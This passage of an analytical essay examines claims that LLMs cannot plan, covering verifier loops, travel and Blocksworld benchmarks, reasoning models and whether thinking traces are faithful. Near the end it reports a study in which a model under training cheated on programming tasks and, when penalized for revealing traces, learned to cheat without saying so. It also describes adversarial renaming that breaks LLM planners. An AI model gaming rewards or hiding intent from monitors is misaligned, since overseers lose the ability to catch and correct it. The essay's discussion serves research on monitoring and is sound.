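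The match with the formula's 82% is a coincidence, because GPT-4 had already got all these problems wrong once and each new prompt contained new information. If the 50 Blocksworld problems were typical of GPT-4's failures, its overall success rate with back-prompting would be about 88%, close to the 87% that Stechly and colleagues found when the verifier reported the first error.

The Mystery Blocksworld result shows the limit of the design. VAL's feedback is just as accurate when "pick up" is called "attack", so the failure must lie with the LLM, which rarely proposes a good plan and makes little use of the feedback. Kambhampati suggests varying the prompts to get more diverse guesses. He interprets Tree of Thoughts, a method in which an LLM explores several lines of reasoning, as a way of varying prompts by hand. His group came within 4% of its result on the Game of 24 by drawing 150 samples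 and checking them.

### The travel-planning test

Blocksworld is a toy problem, so the group also tried the design on TravelPlanner, a public benchmark of travel requests. A typical request is for a three-day trip from Washington to Myrtle Beach for one person with $1,400 to spend. The itinerary has to stay within the budget, use real flights and hotels, and meet common-sense constraints, such as not sending the traveller to the same restaurant every day.

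Kambhampati's slides say that GPT-4-Turbo solved only 0.6% of 1,000 such requests. According to *TREK* (2026), which introduces a later travel benchmark, this score comes from an agent that had to look up information in six databases as well as plan. In *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework*, Gundawar, Verma and colleagues (2024) used an easier version that supplies the information in the prompt, and a different set of 180 requests. GPT-4-Turbo alone solved 8 of these (4.4%), and with up to ten rounds of LLM-Modulo it solved 37 (20.6%). The 20.6% should therefore be compared with the 4.4%, not with the 0.6% on the slides.

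Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, repeated the test with newer models and added three scheduling tasks. On TravelPlanner, GPT-4o rose from 8.3% to 23.9% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 4.4% to 25%. GPT-4o gained more on some of the added tasks, rising from 56.1% to 83.3% in calendar scheduling and from 3.4% to 40% in arranging a trip through several cities.

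These comparisons make the design look somewhat better than it is, because the critics were the benchmarks' own evaluation programs. The LLM alone had one attempt, while LLM-Modulo could make up to ten and get feedback on the errors in each. Even with that advantage, it failed to solve about three-quarters of the TravelPlanner requests.

Other systems have since scored much higher with the same LLM. *TriFlow* (2025) reports 91.1% on the 180 requests with GPT-4o, using separate stages for retrieving information, planning and up to eight rounds of refinement. GPT-4o can therefore do better than its low scores in 2024, and a plain loop of guesses and criticism was not the best way to use it.

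### Verifiers or solvers

A system that needs formal machinery anyway could use it for the planning too. In *LLM+P* (2023), an LLM translates an English description of the problem into PDDL. An ordinary planner then solves the problem, and the LLM translates the solution back into English. On a set of robot planning problems, this method produced optimal plans for most, while LLMs planning alone mostly failed to produce even workable ones.

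Having the LLM translate the problem into PDDL for a planner to solve has several advantages. The LLM only converts text from one format to another, which it is generally agreed to do well. The planner can find the shortest plan or report that none exists, and unfamiliar names don't affect it. The number of guesses no longer matters because the LLM doesn't propose plans. The verifier VAL needs the same PDDL description as a planner, so in Blocksworld anyone who can run the verifier can also run the solver. Kambhampati and colleagues concede that where a solver applies, it can be orders of magnitude more efficient.

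Kambhampati nevertheless calls the translation approach "a bit of a Rube Goldberg approach" and the least ambitious use of an LLM. His main objection is that many problems don't fit a solver's formal language. Verifiers are easier to combine: one can check a plan's timing, another its fuel use and a third its safety, so no single program has to check the whole plan. He compares this to mission planning at NASA, where each specialist reviews a proposed plan and certifies only that they have "no objection".

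That is a good argument for problems where the checks are partial or take the form of a simulator. It also explains why anyone would use an LLM at all, a question Kambhampati raises under the heading of "shoe-horning". In programming, for example, no general solver turns a request into correct code, but unit tests can run the code on sample inputs and check the results. An LLM that writes code until the tests pass is a simple LLM-Modulo system.

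Travel planning is a weaker example for him. *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools* (2024) describes a system in which GPT-4 turns TravelPlanner requests into code for Z3, a solver for logical and arithmetic constraints. Z3 then searches for an itinerary for up to 30 minutes per request. This appears to be the "FormalVerify" system that *TriFlow* treats as the best earlier result, with a score close to TriFlow's own 91.1%. If so, a solver's language could express nearly all of the benchmark's requirements, and the solver approach scored far higher than LLM-Modulo on the group's own showcase task.

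Language models and planners can also work together. Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4's faulty plans to LPG, a planner that starts from a draft and repairs it. In Blocksworld, LPG needed 8.9 search steps on average from GPT-4's draft and 15.8 from an empty one. In Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4's draft did not shorten the search (16.1 steps against 15.8). The repaired Blocksworld plans were also somewhat lower in quality, averaging 10.8 actions against 8.5 when LPG started from an empty draft.

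### Who writes the verifier

Kambhampati often points out that simulators "don't fall from the sky". Someone also has to write the verifiers, and his guarantee is only as good as they are. The benchmark's makers had already written them for the scheduling tests, but an ordinary traveller has no program to check a holiday plan.

Kambhampati says LLMs can also help build the critics. Gundawar and colleagues asked GPT-4-Turbo to write the code for the travel critics, and after small repairs, mostly to syntax and function calls, it worked as well as the original. They could tell because they had the original code to compare it with. Someone starting without it would have to read the generated code and judge whether it captures what they want, though that is still less work than checking every plan by hand.

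A critic's checks can also be correct but leave out part of the task. One of the scheduling tasks was to meet as many friends as possible in a day. The critic in Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues' system checked only that each meeting was feasible, so it could have accepted a plan to meet just one friend.

For many tasks, nobody can specify what makes an answer correct. Kambhampati acknowledges that formal verifiers may be unavailable for tasks with a wide scope. People or LLMs then have to act as the critics. The system continues to generate and check answers in a loop, but it no longer guarantees that the answers it accepts are correct. It may still be worth using, since several fallible checks are usually better than none.

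A faulty critic matters more when the LLM rarely generates correct plans. Suppose a critic accepts every correct plan but also 1% of the wrong ones, and the system returns the first plan it accepts. If 35% of the generated plans are correct, about 98% of the returned plans would be correct. If only 1 in 600 is correct, that share would fall to about 14%, because the wrong plans that pass the critic would outnumber the correct ones. More rounds wouldn't help, since they also give wrong plans more chances to pass.

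## Reasoning models and the dispute over the thesis

A month after the Bangkok keynote, OpenAI released o1, the first of the reasoning models. These models get extra training on problems whose answers a program can check, and before answering they write text that researchers call a thinking trace. Kambhampati changed his talks to address them. According to the Translational AI Center, his March 2025 lecture was to cover extra computation when a model is used, extra training beforehand, and whether the generated text is really reasoning.

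Kambhampati's opponents can now argue from his own test. In his experiments, a plan counted as a success if a program found that it worked, so they can argue that a model that passes this test on new problems can plan, whatever goes on inside it. People who want a plan or a proof don't need to understand how the model found it, just as they hire experts without understanding how experts think. The models also have considerable achievements. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), John Pavlus mentions gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and a famous open problem that an OpenAI model solved in one attempt in May 2026.

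A chapter of *Reasoning Models and Planning*, a podcast interview with Kambhampati released on 29 April 2026, is titled "Does it matter how they work if they answer the questions we care about?" One reason it might matter is that knowing how a model works helps people predict where it will fail, which is very useful if they can't check the answers.

### Planning without help

Kambhampati's own group produced some of the first evidence against the simple version of his claim. *A Systematic Evaluation of the Planning and Scheduling Abilities* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2025) tested o1-preview, an early version of o1, on the same 600 problems previously given to GPT-4. Without a worked example, o1-preview solved 97.8% of them in Blocksworld and 52.8% in Mystery Blocksworld, where GPT-4 had solved one of the 600. The weaknesses remained, though they were smaller. o1-preview solved 37.3%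 of problems when the names were random strings, and about 24% of problems with 6 to 20 blocks. When a problem had no solution, it recognized this only about a quarter of the time and wrote a full plan in more than half the cases.

The group accepted that this was a significant improvement but said accuracy alone was a misleading measure, because o1 was slow and its costs were high and unpredictable. In a case study, other approaches did just as well for the same money. o1 also improved when the group put it in a loop with a verifier.

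Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) have since run a harder test in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, generating 360 new problems in eight domains from the International Planning Competition. The paper first appeared as *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, and the current version includes a 2026 model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The Blocksworld problems had up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in the original test by Kambhampati's group. Each LLM had one attempt and no tools, and VAL checked the plans. The ordinary planners had 30 minutes per problem. The table shows how many problems each system solved.

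| System | Type | Familiar names | Random strings as names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | LLM | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | Planner | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | LLM | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar | Planner | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | LLM | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA | Planner | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek R1 | LLM | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | LLM | 20 | 0 |

These figures are hard to reconcile with the claim that "LLMs can't plan". Scorpion Maidu and DecStar each won a track of the 2023 competition, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more problems than either. Gemini also nearly passed the renaming test, which was the best evidence for that claim in the 2024 talks. It solved 14 fewer problems, or 6%, when the names were scrambled.

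The lead over the planners comes from two domains with repetitive plans, making sandwiches for children and collecting spanners, where Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 89 problems and Scorpion Maidu solved 53. In the other six domains, Scorpion Maidu solved 181 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 156. One of the six was Sokoban, a puzzle in which boxes can be pushed but not pulled, so a careless push can make the goal unreachable. Kambhampati thinks planning matters most in environments like this. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 of the 45 Sokoban problems, and the planner solved 22. The planners also ran on a single processor core, whereas an LLM needs a large cluster of specialized chips.

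Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to give a valid plan for 115 of the 360 problems, and a user would need a verifier such as VAL to identify those failures. So the model can plan alone, in the ordinary sense of the words, but without the guarantee that Kambhampati asks for.

Random names may also be too easy a test. In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, Obadinma and Zhu (2026) trained a small LLM to invent new names for the terms in planning problems, rewarding it when a DeepSeek reasoning model failed to produce a correct plan. The renaming didn't change the logic, and a solver confirmed that every renamed problem still had a solution. In a simple grid task, fetching a key to open a door, DeepSeek R1 succeeded 83% of the time with the normal names, 73% with random words and 14% with the names the small LLM invented. In Blocksworld the figures were 89%, 56%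 and 33%.

Obadinma and Zhu report drops of more than 70%, but only 3 of their 24 combinations of task, model and planning method dropped by more than 70 percentage points. The two models in their main tests, R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini, date from 2025, so it would be risky to assume that Gemini 3.1 Pro is equally fragile. Few real problems use names chosen to confuse, but the result still shows how much these two models relied on the words.

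Feedback from a verifier, over at most three rounds, raised R1's score on the hostile Blocksworld problems from 33% to 76%, as Kambhampati would hope. More surprisingly, a method in which the LLM translates the problem for a solver did worst of all. With R1, its score fell from 98% to 3% on the key-and-door task. The names don't affect the solver, but the LLM has to understand the problem before it can translate it. When Obadinma and Zhu asked R1 to guess the ordinary meaning of each hostile name, it usually guessed correctly, and it planned well with its own translations, so it evidently had the abilities it needed but failed to combine them.

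### Reasoning or better retrieval

Kambhampati explains the improvement by saying that the verifier has moved. In LLM-Modulo, it checks plans while the user waits. In reasoning models, it does its work during training. Kambhampati and colleagues, in a position paper for ICML 2026, describe the process for DeepSeek R1:

1. The developers collect many problems whose answers a program can check.
2. The LLM makes several attempts at each, writing a trace and then an answer.
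3. The program checks the answers and ignores the traces.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the LLM to make the successful attempts more likely.

They call this "compiling the signal from the verifier into the model parameters" and quote a saying attributed to Marvin Minsky that intelligence consists of shifting the test part of "generate and test" into the generator.

This description is fair, and Kambhampati deserves some credit. He had argued that LLMs needed verifiers, and adding verifiers to the training is a large part of what made the new models better. But using verifiers in training doesn't justify the claim that an LLM can't plan on its own. A student whose teacher marked the practice problems can still solve the exam problems alone. Training can't pass on the verifier's soundness, though, because the verifier guarantees only the answers it checks, and it doesn't check any when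 the model is in use.

It leaves open whether the trained model reasons or retrieves solved cases, a question the podcast also discusses. Corrêa and colleagues found from Gemini 3.1 Pro's traces that it regularly recognized four of the eight domains behind the random names and never recognized the other four. If it were mainly retrieving, scrambling the names should have hurt it less in the domains it recognized. Scrambling reduced the number of problems it solved from 104 to 97 in those domains and from 141 to 134 in the others. The numbers are small, but they give no sign that its success depended on recognizing the domain.

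Retrieval is a weaker explanation for how OpenAI's model solved a famous open problem in May 2026. The model could draw on related mathematics, as any mathematician would, but it had no known solution to retrieve. Kambhampati could still call this approximate retrieval, but if the term covers solving such a problem, we can no longer infer much from it about what LLMs can't do.

The result is also not a case of Clever Hans, because the model needed only one attempt and no questioner knew the answer. Kambhampati's advice about external checks still holds, though, because mathematicians have to verify a solution before they rely on it.

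Kambhampati also said in a 2024 slide that LLMs cannot plan the orchestration of agents, that is, work out which agent should do what and when. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, provides relevant evidence in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. It estimates how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. The estimate was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 it was up to 27 hours for public models, on tasks with checkable answers that mostly involve software.

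A model probably could not finish several days' work without deciding what to do in what order, and changing the plan when something fails. As a general statement about LLMs, the slide is out of date. METR's evidence is indirect, because completing a task isn't the same as directing other agents, and a program crash serves as a kind of external criticism. A 50% success rate is also far below what a planning researcher would call reliable.

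### What thinking traces reveal

Since 2025, Kambhampati has put much of his effort into a different question: whether a thinking trace shows how the model reached its answer. The traces of large models are nearly impossible to check because they run to many pages of loose English. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) therefore built a small case in *Beyond Semantics* in which a program could check everything.

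They trained transformers with about 380 million parameters, from scratch, to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Each of the 500,000 training examples contained a maze, a trace and a correct path. The trace was a log of A*, a standard search algorithm, recording the squares it considered and their estimated costs. They then made a second training set by shuffling the traces, so that each maze kept its correct path but came with the log of a search through another maze. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 test mazes of each kind that the models solved.

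| Training data | Same kind of maze | Mazes with long corridors | Open caves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Paths and correct traces | 79.9 | 54.0 | 0.0 |
| Paths and swapped traces | 83.3 | 52.6 | 11.7 |

Traces helped a great deal, and it made little difference whether they matched the maze. The model trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid one for the maze it was solving. In a second pair of models, trained on another kind of maze with loops, the one trained on swapped traces did much better than the one trained on correct traces (89.1% against 56.2%). When Valmeekam and colleagues trained on a mixture of correct and swapped traces, accuracy dipped and then recovered as the swapped share approached 100%. They infer that consistency matters more than correctness in the traces.

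Reinforcement learning didn't make the traces more reliable either. It raised the accuracy of the correct-trace model in the second pair from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct answers that came with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The training rewarded only the answers, which helps explain the drop.

Trace length is also a poor measure of effort. Kambhampati and colleagues report that a model trained on complicated mazes often failed on an empty grid, which A* solves with almost no search, and wrote extremely long traces, sometimes until it reached its length limit.

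From this and related work they argue that researchers should stop calling the traces thoughts. A model may write "aha", but that word doesn't show that it has had an insight. They suggest thinking of the trace as an addition to the prompt that the model has learned to write for itself. For a task T, some extra text A makes a correct answer more likely:

Pr(the LLM solves T, given T and A) > Pr(the LLM solves T, given T alone)

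This inequality can hold even if A makes no sense to a person. The group admits that the idea is speculative. In practice, they worry that traces lead people to trust wrong answers. In one of the group's studies, people who saw a trace or a summary of it alongside an answer were more likely to accept the answer when it was wrong.

The maze study itself contains some of the best evidence on the other side. When the model trained on correct traces solved a maze of the kind it had trained on, its trace was valid 97.7% of the time. A trace counted as valid only if it led to the path the model gave. The share dropped to 51.8% on the hardest mazes, but those traces ran to more than 4,000 tokens, and a single wrong step made a trace invalid even if it was still useful. The swapped traces show that a model can do without a meaningful trace on this task, but not that a model with a meaningful trace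 ignores it, and still less that a large model does so on a hard mathematics problem. The group did get broadly similar results when it fine-tuned an existing model with 8 billion parameters, which gives slightly more reason to extend the findings to larger models.

There is also evidence from large models that traces carry information. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) used an LLM to monitor another that OpenAI was training on programming tasks. A monitor that read the model's traces caught it cheating far more often than one that saw only its actions. However, when the researchers penalized traces that revealed an intention to cheat, the model learned to cheat without mentioning it. Kambhampati and colleagues cite the same study in support of their own position. The traces Corrêa and colleagues read were also informative, since Gemini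 3.1 Pro named the puzzles it recognized. The completeness of those traces is disputed, because Kambhampati and colleagues say that Google doesn't release the real ones.

Even people who build these models have doubts. In NYU's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, a notice about the Quanta essay, Pavel Izmailov, who also works with Anthropic's reasoning team, says the chances that current training encourages faithful traces are "not very high". Kambhampati's position is milder than his slogan. He accepts that a trace may sometimes mean what it appears to mean, but objects to relying on it. The evidence supports this position, but not the claim that traces are meaningless. A monitor that catches some cheating is still worth having, as long as nobody treats the lack of an alert as proof of good behaviour.

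### Agents and safety

For safety-critical uses, Kambhampati and colleagues advise against depending on traces and recommend that a third party verify the model's decisions. They treat an agent's calls to outside tools differently from its trace. Only the model has to interpret the trace, but a tool call has to be interpretable by the program that receives it. A tool call can also have effects, such as deleting a file, that the agent can't undo by writing "wait" in its trace.

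Kambhampati had already warned in 2024 against letting LLMs plan their own calls to outside services, a warning that follows from the rest of his argument. A bad plan does no harm until someone acts on it, but an agent acts on its plan at once, perhaps before anyone has checked it. Better planning makes such mistakes rarer but not reversible, so the warning has held up better than the claim about orchestration. His group has since responded by extending LLM-Modulo to treat tool calls as steps towards a solution and to control the model while it runs.

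In the 2026 podcast he also distinguishes the safety of agents from existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future. The summary of *Reasoning Models and Planning* lists the distinction among the topics, and one chapter is titled "Existential risk vs real safety work". The title suggests some impatience with the existential side of the debate, but the hosts may have chosen the wording, and a chapter title is weak evidence of his views.
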